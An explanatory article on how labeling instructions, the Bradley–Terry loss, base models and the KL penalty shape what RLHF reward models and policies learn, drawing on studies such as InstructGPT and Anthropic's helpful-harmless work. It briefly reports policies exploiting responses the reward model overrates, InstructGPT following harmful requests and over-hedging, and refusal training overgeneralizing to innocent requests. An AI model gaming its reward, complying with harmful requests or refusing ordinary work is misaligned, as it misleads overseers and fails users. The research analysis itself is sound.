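# How labeling instructions shape what a reward model learns

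## From labeling instructions to a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It is useful where no program can check the answer, such as whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. Developers ask people to compare responses, then train a second model to predict their choices. Researchers applied the method in 2017 to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to text summaries. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows users' requests.

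Developers pay labelers to judge responses according to labeling instructions, which consist of a question and any accompanying definitions, priorities and examples. A reward model predicts the labelers' choices and gives each response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model, called the "policy" in this role, to produce responses that score highly. The mathematics gives considerable support to the idea that a reward model learns whatever developers ask labelers to prefer, but it also allows for several other influences on the score.

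### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This gave them a starting model that could respond to requests tolerably well.

They then collected comparisons, which are judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they had a labeler rank between four and nine responses sampled from their models. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

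The reward model is a modified language model. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer (the one that predicts the next piece of text), and trained it to take a prompt and a response and output one number. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that in the most common design, the score comes from the model's internal state at the end of the response.

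Last comes the training of the policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity that the algorithm maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

reward − β × ln(policy's probability of the response ÷ starting model's probability of the response)

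The penalty grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a policy trained on the score alone can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

Developers have varied this recipe considerably since 2022, but they still train reward models on comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. An AI labeler, a language model prompted to judge, compared the responses instead of contractors.

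### From choices to a score

Labelers produce choices and the reward model produces numbers, so developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model sets the probability that a labeler prefers A to

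P(A over B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is one half. It rises to 73% if the first scores one point higher and falls to 27% if it scores one point lower. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of the alternatives.

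Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices labelers actually made become as probable as possible under this formula. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −ln[1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))].

If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the scores only slightly. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the scores more strongly toward ranking the chosen response higher.

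Now suppose that many labelers compare the same two responses and that a share p of them choose A. The average loss over their answers is

L(Δ) = −p × ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − σ(Δ)), with σ(Δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(Δ) equals p, and solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score for response A minus the score for response B approaches the log-odds that labelers choose A over B.

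In a hypothetical example, labelers compare a long and a short response to a user's question. When developers ask which response is more helpful, 70% of labelers choose the long one, and the reward gap in its favor approaches ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or +0.85. When developers ask the same labelers which response is more concise, 20% choose the long one, and the gap approaches ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or −1.39. The gap changes sign because developers asked a different question about the same two responses.

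A standard reward model receives only the prompt and the response, not that question, so the instructions influence it only through the labels. Suppose a developer pools the two sets of answers in equal numbers. The long response now wins 45% of the comparisons, the gap settles near −0.20, and the reward model scores the two responses almost equally, even though labelers had a clear preference under either question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, ran into a similar problem in its early experiments, where reward models trained on a mixture of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up spurious cues such as text format. One remedy is to keep the question with the data, as *Omni-Reward* (2025) does by pairing each recorded preference with the written criterion that labelers applied.

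Outside an invented example, the log-odds reading depends on assumptions that Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The assumptions are that each response has a fixed underlying value, that each labeler perceives this value with a personal bias and picks whichever response seems better, and that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution across labelers. If the curve were Gaussian instead, the same 70% would correspond to a gap of a different size but the same sign. Sun and colleagues argue that the order of the responses is enough to pick the best of several. Policy training also depends on the size of the gap, which determines how strongly the reward counts against the penalty.

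The larger difficulty is getting enough data. Sun and colleagues count about 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons on public leaderboards that rank chatbots by paired comparisons, so the average model takes part in over 26,000. In reward modeling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. A single labeler's verdict makes p either 0 or 1, and the log-odds of either is infinite. The scores stay finite and sensible because the network must use the same parameters for every pair, so its estimate for one pair draws on thousands of similar ones. The log-odds formula therefore describes kinds of pairs more than any one pair. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with the features the network receives.

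*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, tested the Bradley–Terry formula directly by grouping held-out comparisons by score gap and measuring how often the labeler had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons, the results lay very close to the Bradley–Terry curve. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident, meaning that labelers chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the gap implied. The formula therefore held well on average for new pairs of the same kind as the training data.

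### The claim under test

The claim that a reward model learns whatever developers ask labelers to prefer can be tested by changing only the labeling instructions and keeping the prompts, responses, labelers and pretrained model the same. If the claim is right, labelers' choices will shift to match the new instructions. The gaps between reward scores will shift to the log-odds of the new choices, on unseen responses as well as on the compared ones, and a policy trained on the new scores will behave as the new instructions describe. The claim is wrong if the link from instructions to labels, from labels to reward, or from reward to policy fails, and each link is also affected by something besides the instructions.

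#### Instructions to labels

A labeler's answer depends on more than the written question. Ouyang and colleagues say their labelers' preferences also depended on the setting (a paid job) and on who gave the instructions. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI had selected them with a screening test, and its researchers settled edge cases with them in a shared chat room, so much of the guidance they followed may never have been in the instruction document.

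To test how much the particular labelers mattered, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop was small, but all five groups came from the same pool, had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about labelers from a different population.

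Even a clear instruction can fail at this stage. The Anthropic researchers told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. The crowdworkers still often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking. Anthropic had not expected much fact-checking and had largely let workers define helpfulness by their own intuitions. A reward model that correctly learns such labels will score a response higher for including a plausible link, whether or not the link works.

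Instructions may also name several qualities at once. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists both helpfulness and conciseness among the criteria for labeling the reward-model data of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These two qualities conflicted in the example above, so a labeler comparing the long and short responses has to choose between them. A more speculative possibility, raised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), is that one person's labels shift systematically as their state changes during the work, and that this shift carries over to the reward model.

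#### Labels to reward

A reward model can learn only from differences between the responses labelers saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) shows how restrictive this can be. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses to everyday chatbot requests. They had curated the responses to express different values: secular or traditional, and centered on self-expression or on economic and physical security ("survival" values in the survey literature). Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive and matched only 41% of the human preferences.

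This matters because developers usually sample the responses for labeling from such models. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses contained no traditional or no survival-oriented option. Instructions to choose the response closest to their own values would do little for labelers whose values none of the four expressed. Zhang and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy. When they asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%. They classified the responses with an AI judge that agreed with their own labels 80 to 91% of the time, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the increases are large enough to leave little doubt about their direction.

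What a reward model learns also depends on the language model it starts from, which was already trained on a vast amount of text and is only modified by the comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of reward models, one from Meta's Llama and one from Google's Gemma, on the same comparisons with the same settings. They then scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about love and relationships lower. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training, then stabilized about a third of the way through without closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a third base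 model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point.

These experiments used small models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and one-word answers to questions that ordinary comparison data probably barely covers. The results suggest that labels determine the reward on matters they cover, and that elsewhere the reward model relies on what it inherited from the base model. They don't show that the base model outweighs the labels where labels are plentiful. Since no set of comparisons covers everything a policy might write, the reward model will always rely on the base model for some outputs.

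#### Reward to policy

Because of the penalty term, the best possible policy depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Under the objective given earlier, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward ÷ β). A response that the starting model would almost never write therefore stays rare unless its reward is very high. Christian and colleagues state the same formula, but their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.

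The same formula shows how a majority preference among labelers can become something the policy does almost every time. Suppose the starting model writes the long and the short response equally often. Under the helpfulness question, with β = 1, the trained policy produces the long one 70% of the time, matching the share of labelers who chose it. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it does so 97% of the time. Under the conciseness question, β = 0.25 brings the long response down to 0.4%. The labelers' answers to each question are the same at either value of β, so the developer's choice of β determines whether the policy reproduces their split or nearly eliminates the minority view.

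Real training only approximates this optimum, and it moves the policy away from the responses that labelers compared. The good calibration that Anthropic found applied to the range of scores in its data. When training pushed the policy toward much higher scores, Anthropic saw significant robustness failures, and a high reward no longer reliably meant that people would like the response.

Ouyang and colleagues describe a case in which a labeling instruction may have affected a model's behavior. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and then listed possibilities. The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that labelers therefore favored responses that hedged, that the reward model learned this preference,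 and that the policy learned it from the reward model. They did not test this by removing the instruction and retraining, and they wrote that the exact effect of different instruction sets needed more study. Outsiders can seldom do that study because developers normally keep their labeling instructions private, as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*.

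## What happens when labelers are asked a different question

Five studies published between 2022 and 2025 each carry out part of the test just described, in which only the labeling instructions change. Together they give good reason to think the question labelers are asked matters, although one rewording had no detectable effect and another shifted people's answers in a direction its writers did not intend.

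### Rewording the question in a driving game

The study that comes closest to changing only the wording is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which used a simple computer game. Every participant first drove a delivery van around a grid and learned the game's rewards. Moving uses fuel, reaching the destination earns a large bonus, and hitting a sheep brings a large penalty and ends the game. The researchers then showed participants pairs of short paths driven by the van and asked them to choose one from each pair. They discarded the answers of people who failed a comprehension and attention test. Since the remaining participants all knew the same rewards, the researchers could see how the question changed how they used that knowledge.

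The "preference models" of the title are rules that a person might follow in turning known rewards into a choice. One rule looks at what the van earned along the path, called the partial return. The other looks at how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving, called regret. When moves have no random outcomes, the two quantities are

partial return = sum of the rewards along the path

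regret = best total possible from the start − (partial return + best total still possible from where the path ends)

Each rule then uses the same function σ as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(partial return of A − partial return of B), or

P(A over B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A).

Both paths in a pair began on the same square, so the best total from the start cancels out of the second formula. A person who follows the regret rule therefore chooses the path with the higher possible final score.

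The partial-return and regret rules can lead to sharply different predictions. Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. The van starts five moves from the destination. On path A, it makes three moves, picks up a coin and ends six moves away. On path B, it makes three moves straight toward the destination and ends two moves away. The van earns −2 on path A and −3 on path B, so under the partial-return rule the labeler has a 73% chance of choosing A. But the best possible final score is 42 after path A and 45 after path B, so under the regret rule that chance is only 5%.

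The researchers assigned nine people to each of three questions. The first group answered a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" The second answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question was meant to draw attention to partial return, and the third to regret. All three groups judged the same pairs of paths, and each produced between 434 and 442 usable choices.

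Regret fitted the neutral group's choices much better than partial return did. A version of the regret rule that always picks the path with less regret matched 69.9% of those choices, while the equivalent rule for partial return matched 54.8%, only slightly better than chance. People asked simply which path they preferred were mostly judging how well the van was driven.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016). But participants in this group still gave some weight to where the van ended up, which the question had invited them to ignore. Asking about decision-making barely changed the match with regret, which was 68.7%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count this as a small move in the intended direction. A second measure, the probability that the regret rule assigns to the answers, did move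 that way, but that difference was also well within the range of chance (p = 0.69). Most likely, the new wording changed little because the neutral group was already answering something close to the decision-making question.

The statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, although only nine people made all the choices in a group. One or two participants with unusual habits could account for much of a ten-point difference, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests.

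A follow-up experiment casts doubt on whether developers can predict the effect of a wording by reading it. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a sensible decision could lead to a bad result. They asked one group of ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge the points earned and the position reached, including the effects of luck. The answers moved only slightly toward that rule but significantly toward regret, which judges the decision and ignores luck. The question about decision-making, which was meant to favor regret, lowered the share of choices that matched regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, although this drop may have been due to chance.

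For the original experiment, the researchers proposed candidate questions, shortlisted three for each rule and held a ranked-choice vote. The vote reflected what experts expected each question to do, but in three of the four cases the answers did not move detectably toward the rule the experts had in mind.

### Wording compared with training and extra information

Developers may also give labelers training or extra information along with the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested both in the same game.

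In the training experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities. Participants labeled six practice pairs without guidance, then learned the rule and saw a detailed example. They labeled six more pairs with feedback, read a warning about how not to choose, and labeled a final six. This is closer to how professional labelers are onboarded than a change of wording is. In the other experiment, with 39 to 43 people per group, the researchers showed participants each path's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. That would be impossible in ordinary labeling, where nobody knows the true rewards, but it gives an idea of how much people's answers can change.

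| What changed | Choices matching partial return | Choices matching regret |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training, plus a matching question | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Figures shown on screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

Each cell compares the neutral group with the group the researchers tried to influence. For partial return, the increase was about 10 percentage points from rewording the question, 22 from training and 27 from showing the figures. For regret, only training and showing the figures had a clear effect. The starting percentages differ between rows partly because the experiment with displayed figures used a selection of pairs the researchers had designed, while the other two used randomly generated paths. The changes within a row are therefore more informative than the levels.

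The middle row measures the combined effect of training and a new question. Trained participants answered a question such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the neutral group answered the usual one about preference. The new question names the exact quantity to compare, and it might have had a considerable effect even on untrained people, provided they understood it. The experiment can't separate the two influences, so it doesn't show that wording accounts for 10 points and training for the other 12.

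Trained participants followed the rule whether or not they agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, and those trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. Both groups' choices matched the rule they had learned about 75% of the time. This is useful to a developer who wants labelers to apply a policy, but a reward model trained on such labels would learn that policy, which some labelers thought was wrong in many cases.

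Training carried over less reliably to new material. When participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a visually different space game, those trained on partial return still followed it much more often than the neutral group did (86.3% against 60.0%). Those trained on regret followed it about as often as the neutral group (72.6% against 72.9%). Regret takes more work to calculate, and participants trained on it reported more trouble staying focused and less confidence in their calculations. The researchers suspect fatigue, but they also attribute part of the result to the neutral group already choosing in line with regret most of the time. Detailed instructions can evidently require more effort than labelers will keep up over a long session, and adding detail may then achieve very little.

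*Skywork-Reward-V2* contains a comparable experiment on text. Labelers checked recorded preferences between AI responses under one of three arrangements. In the simplest, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that particular case. In the third, they followed a full protocol with rules for different kinds of task. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but make the final decision themselves.

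The researchers added each set of labels to the same starting data, trained a reward model and measured its average score on public benchmarks, which are collections of comparisons with known answers. The starting data alone gave a score of 71.0. Labels from the simplest arrangement raised it to 71.4, labels made with the notes to 72.1, and labels made under the full protocol to 74.2.

The notes and guidelines therefore gave a gain of 0.7 points over showing labelers the responses alone. The gain is small, and the experiment's design leaves room to doubt it. The same people worked under all three arrangements, so the researchers gave them different pairs each time to keep them from remembering earlier answers. Reward models trained on the three sets of pairs before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. Labelers also received the guidelines together with four other kinds of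 information, any of which might have helped.

The further gain of 2.1 points from the full protocol is too large to explain in that way. Much of it may have come from the tools, since a labeler who can search for a fact or run a program no longer has to guess whether a response is right. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who preferred responses with broken links despite an instruction to reward honesty, had a clear enough question and didn't do the checking that a good answer required. The Skywork protocol made checking compulsory. (Its researchers also gained 0.9 points by putting similar human-labeled examples into the prompt of an AI labeler, so examples can help when a machine does the judging.)

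In the game experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people judge by a different standard. The Skywork researchers tried to help people reach better verdicts by roughly the same standard, and they scored the result against benchmark answers that stayed fixed throughout. Their experiment is good evidence that guidance improves labels, but it provides much less evidence that a reward model would learn a different standard if labelers were instructed to use one.

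### From different answers to different models

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether changing the question changes what a model learns from the labels. They split each set of choices into parts of various sizes and fitted a reward function, the game's counterpart of a reward model, to each part. Each reward function was a weighted sum of features of the game, with the weights inferred only from the choices. They then calculated the best way to drive according to each function and checked how well it did under the true rewards. They counted driving as near-optimal if its performance was at least 90% of the way from random to perfect play.

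In the version of the game without tunnels, both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did. This suggests that rewording the question can change the learned reward and, through it, behavior. However, the researchers judged this from the shape of the curves and did not run a statistical test. The decision-making question also improved the learned rewards despite barely changing labelers' choices, which is a little odd. Either a few altered choices were unusually informative or some of the improvement was noise.

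Training people on partial return raised the match with the rule by 22 points, but the reward functions fitted to their choices often led to poor driving. The problem was which pairs of paths the participants had seen. If both paths in a pair contain three moves, adding 5 points to the reward for every move adds 15 to each path, so the difference between them and the predicted choice stay the same. The data therefore can't be used to tell whether the extra 5 points belong there. The extra points matter a great deal for the van's driving, because if each move earns points, the best plan is to keep driving and never arrive.

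Adding a constant to every score is harmless for a chatbot reward model that scores whole responses, but in the game it can ruin the policy. Comparisons in which one path finishes early help determine the constant, and the randomly generated pairs included too few of them. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often. People had followed the instruction well, but the pairs they judged could not convey everything in it. Instructions about values face a similar difficulty, because Zhang and colleagues found a narrow range of values in sampled chatbot responses.

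The game differs considerably from language model training. In most chatbot training, a labeler judges one complete response, so there is little difference between the reward so far and the quality of the decisions. The difference could reappear when labelers judge AI systems over many steps, which is where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful. A neural network that scores text can also learn the wrong thing from labels in far more ways than a weighted sum of a few features can.

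Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared models trained on answers to a factual question and a normative question about the same kind of object. The models were classifiers, which sort items into categories, rather than reward models. The factual question was whether an object has some feature, and the normative question was whether the object violates a rule that refers to that feature.

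Suppose an online forum bans insulting comments, and a developer wants labels to train a moderation system. The developer could ask labelers whether a comment contains an insult or whether it breaks the forum's rule. The answers can differ, even though the rule seems to mention only insults. A labeler might recognize an insult between two friends who are plainly joking and still say that the comment breaks no rule, because a labeler asked the second question can consider what the rule is for and whether enforcing it would be reasonable. If the developer instead asked only about insults and applied the rule mechanically, the training data would mark the joke as a violation.

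Balagopalan and colleagues found that people labeled objects differently depending on whether the question was factual or normative. Classifiers trained on the factual labels then gave significantly different judgments from classifiers trained on the normative ones. The type of label could affect performance more than factors that machine-learning researchers usually pay more attention to, including the size of the dataset. If so, a developer trying to improve a system that makes normative judgments may do better to pay for normative labels than for more factual ones.

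This study supports the link from labels to model more strongly than the game does, because the researchers compared trained models directly and the questions differed in a way developers might easily overlook. The same choice arises in safety labeling, where a labeler might be asked whether a response contains medical advice or whether it violates a policy on medical advice. Still, a classifier predicts a verdict on one item, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons and must also produce score gaps of the right size. The study shows that a difference between two questions can carry over into a trained model, but not how large that difference would be in a reward score or how it would affect a policy trained on that score.

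Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant trained language reward models on answers to two different questions. In one part of the data, crowdworkers asked an AI model for help with a task and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more *harmful* response. Anthropic then reversed the second set of choices for training, so the less harmful response became the preferred one. The basic collection contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

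Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant would pick the preferred response about half the time, so these models must have scored the wrong response higher fairly consistently. If a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house, for example, a reward model trained on helpfulness may well favor detailed directions over a refusal, while one trained on harmlessness would favor the refusal.

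Anthropic changed the prompts as well as the question, so this result doesn't prove that the change of question reversed the reward, as it would in the hypothetical comparison of a long and a short response. If Anthropic had asked "Which response is better?" in both cases, workers would usually have chosen the response that did what the user wanted on ordinary requests, but many would have chosen the refusal on requests for help with a crime. A reward model trained only on the ordinary requests would have learned to favor doing what the user wants, and it could have scored below chance on the criminal ones even though the question was the same.

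The difference in prompts also helps explain why combining the two sets worked reasonably well. A reward model trained on both learned to favor helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. The model wasn't given the labelers' question, but the prompt usually indicated which question they had answered. Pooling answers to two questions about the *same* prompts would remove that clue. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers need two sets of judgments on the same pairs. The Safe RLHF project collected such judgments in 2023 by having labelers rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

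### Different priorities for training and evaluation

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled InstructGPT's training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues wrote, this was "what we really care about".

The evaluation instructions define each of the three qualities and give examples. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user phrased it badly, and it isn't overly long or repetitive. So labelers were supposed to count excessive length against helpfulness, but a developer who asked about concision separately would get a separate label for it.

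A truthful response contains accurate information and does not mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the false premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." A harmless response does not harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. The examples rule out demeaning language, bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity. They also rule out sexual or violent content that the user hasn't asked for, but leave open what labelers should do when the user has asked for it.

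For conflicts between these qualities, the instructions contain an explicit rule. Labelers should normally rate the more truthful and harmless response higher. They should favor the more helpful one only if it meets all of the following conditions:

- it is much more helpful than the alternative;
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task does not seem to belong to a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

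If two responses are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers should rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user, the person the task affects most in the real world. If they can't tell which response is more likely to do so, they should record a tie. For borderline cases, the instructions suggest that labelers imagine which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The instructions end by telling labelers to use their best judgment.

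The two orders of priority can produce the same label for one request and different labels for another. For example, one response might be detailed and very useful but contain a small error, while another is accurate but too vague to be of much use. If the user wants help planning a film night, both the evaluation rule and the training priorities favor the detailed response. If the user wants to know how much of a medicine to take, the evaluation rule favors the accurate response, but a labeler who puts helpfulness first might still choose the detailed one.

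The change of priorities probably made no difference for many prompts, because the best response was helpful, truthful and harmless at once. Labelers flagged only about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as containing sensitive content, though this is a rough guide at best, since helpfulness and truthfulness can conflict on any subject. The evaluation results fit this explanation. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, even though the evaluation instructions gave helpfulness a lower priority than the training instructions had. Truthfulness evidently improved despite ranking below helpfulness in training. In tasks such as summarization, where the response should stay within the text provided, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

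The consequences were easier to see when a user asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, they follow the user's instruction even if this could lead to harm. The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and measured how toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful, the continuations were. When the prompt asked for a safe and respectful continuation, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic ones than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's continuations were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

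This is what one would expect from a model that had learned to do what the user asks, whether or not it is harmful. But the whole pattern can't be attributed to the labeling priorities, because OpenAI did not train a second model on labels that put harmlessness first for comparison. The initial fine-tuning on labelers' own answers would also have taught GPT-3 to follow instructions. The model at that stage was the least toxic of those the researchers tested, so the reward-model stage might have made it more toxic. However, the earlier model also produced the least natural continuations, and the researchers suspected that many of them were very short or broken.

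OpenAI also revised the instructions for labeling training data during the project, as it gave labelers feedback, corrected confusing passages and learned more about what it wanted to measure. The published paper reproduces an excerpt from the evaluation instructions but gives little more than the order of priorities from the training instructions. Even a researcher with access to the labels would therefore struggle to trace a particular behavior to a particular sentence in the instructions.

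In one of the revisions, OpenAI stopped asking labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the text. An offensive paragraph would be harmful from a customer-service chatbot, but it could be useful to a researcher building a system to detect offensive language. OpenAI replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group, contained violent content or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Labelers could answer most of these by reading the response, and OpenAI took on more of the decisions about what counted as harm.

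The same uncertainty about context helps explain why OpenAI put helpfulness first during training. To teach a model to refuse, OpenAI would have had to decide which requests it should refuse, and the right answer differs between applications. Ouyang and colleagues also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests would overgeneralize and refuse innocent ones. They left the problem to later versions. The training labels therefore reflected a priority that was practical at the time, and OpenAI knew it would judge the finished model by a different one.

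## What "better overall" leaves to the labeler

OpenAI's evaluation instructions specified which qualities should normally come first and when labelers should make an exception. Developers often ask a much more open question, such as which of two responses is better overall. The answer is a holistic judgment, a single verdict for which the labeler decides how much each quality counts.

Suppose a user asks how to repair a microwave oven that no longer heats. A capacitor inside can hold a lethal charge even after the user unplugs the oven. Response A explains the whole repair, including the work on the high-voltage parts. Response B describes the checks an amateur can do safely and recommends a technician for the rest. Response C declines to help.

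To say which response is better overall, a labeler has to decide which dimensions count, such as completeness, accuracy, safety, length or tone. Even a narrower question, like which response is more helpful, may not settle this. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether labels express real preferences, points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each labeler could answer consistently and still measure something different from the others.

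The labeler also has to decide how much each dimension matters. Two people might agree that A is more complete and B is safer, but choose differently because one of them worries more about the capacitor.

Finally, the labeler has to choose a standpoint, such as what they would want themselves, what this user probably needs, or what the developer would want to publish. The user could be an electrician or a teenager. Ratings also vary with the labeler. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people rate the harmfulness of prompts, participants with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. These traits interacted, so no single trait accounts for a person's ratings.

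The label records only which response the labeler chose, not why. If one labeler chooses response B because it is safer and another chooses it because it is shorter, they produce identical data.

### Why labelers disagree

Leaving these choices open would do little harm if people mostly made them the same way. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that preserve each labeler's answer. In MultiPref, four labelers judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and recorded whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five labelers scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness, and the researchers treated the difference between two scores as a preference.

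The researchers counted a pair as divided if labelers disagreed about which response was better and at least one recorded more than a slight preference. Labelers were divided on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one labeler who significantly preferred it.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, and the most common ones were:

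| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that labelers missed or judged differently | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Refusals account for most of the rest. In 20% of the divided pairs in MultiPref, both responses refused or pushed back, but in different ways.

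The exact figures deserve little weight, because each dataset has 50 pairs, so one pair changes a figure by two percentage points, and the three researchers agreed only moderately. Still, length is clearly near the top in both datasets. How often individual labelers disagree about length is easy to overlook because labelers as a group tend to favor longer responses.

A better labeling question would resolve only some of these disagreements. A developer could tell labelers how much detail it wants or which technical level to assume. It could do less about a request such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server", because it is unclear what the user wanted. One response described itself as a server and another began to act like one. Two labelers who both care about accuracy may also disagree because only one of them notices a mistake. Still, Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate that over 75% of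 the disagreements involved matters such as detail, complexity or an ambiguous request, so it is hard to attribute most disagreement to carelessness.

Using an AI labeler doesn't remove the problem. When the researchers gave a language model a standard judging prompt, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the divided MultiPref pairs, about as often as in the pairs on which people agreed (73.1%). Where people were divided between complying with a request and refusing it, the model chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, a fairly definite weighting that nobody had written down.

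### How a reward model combines different readings

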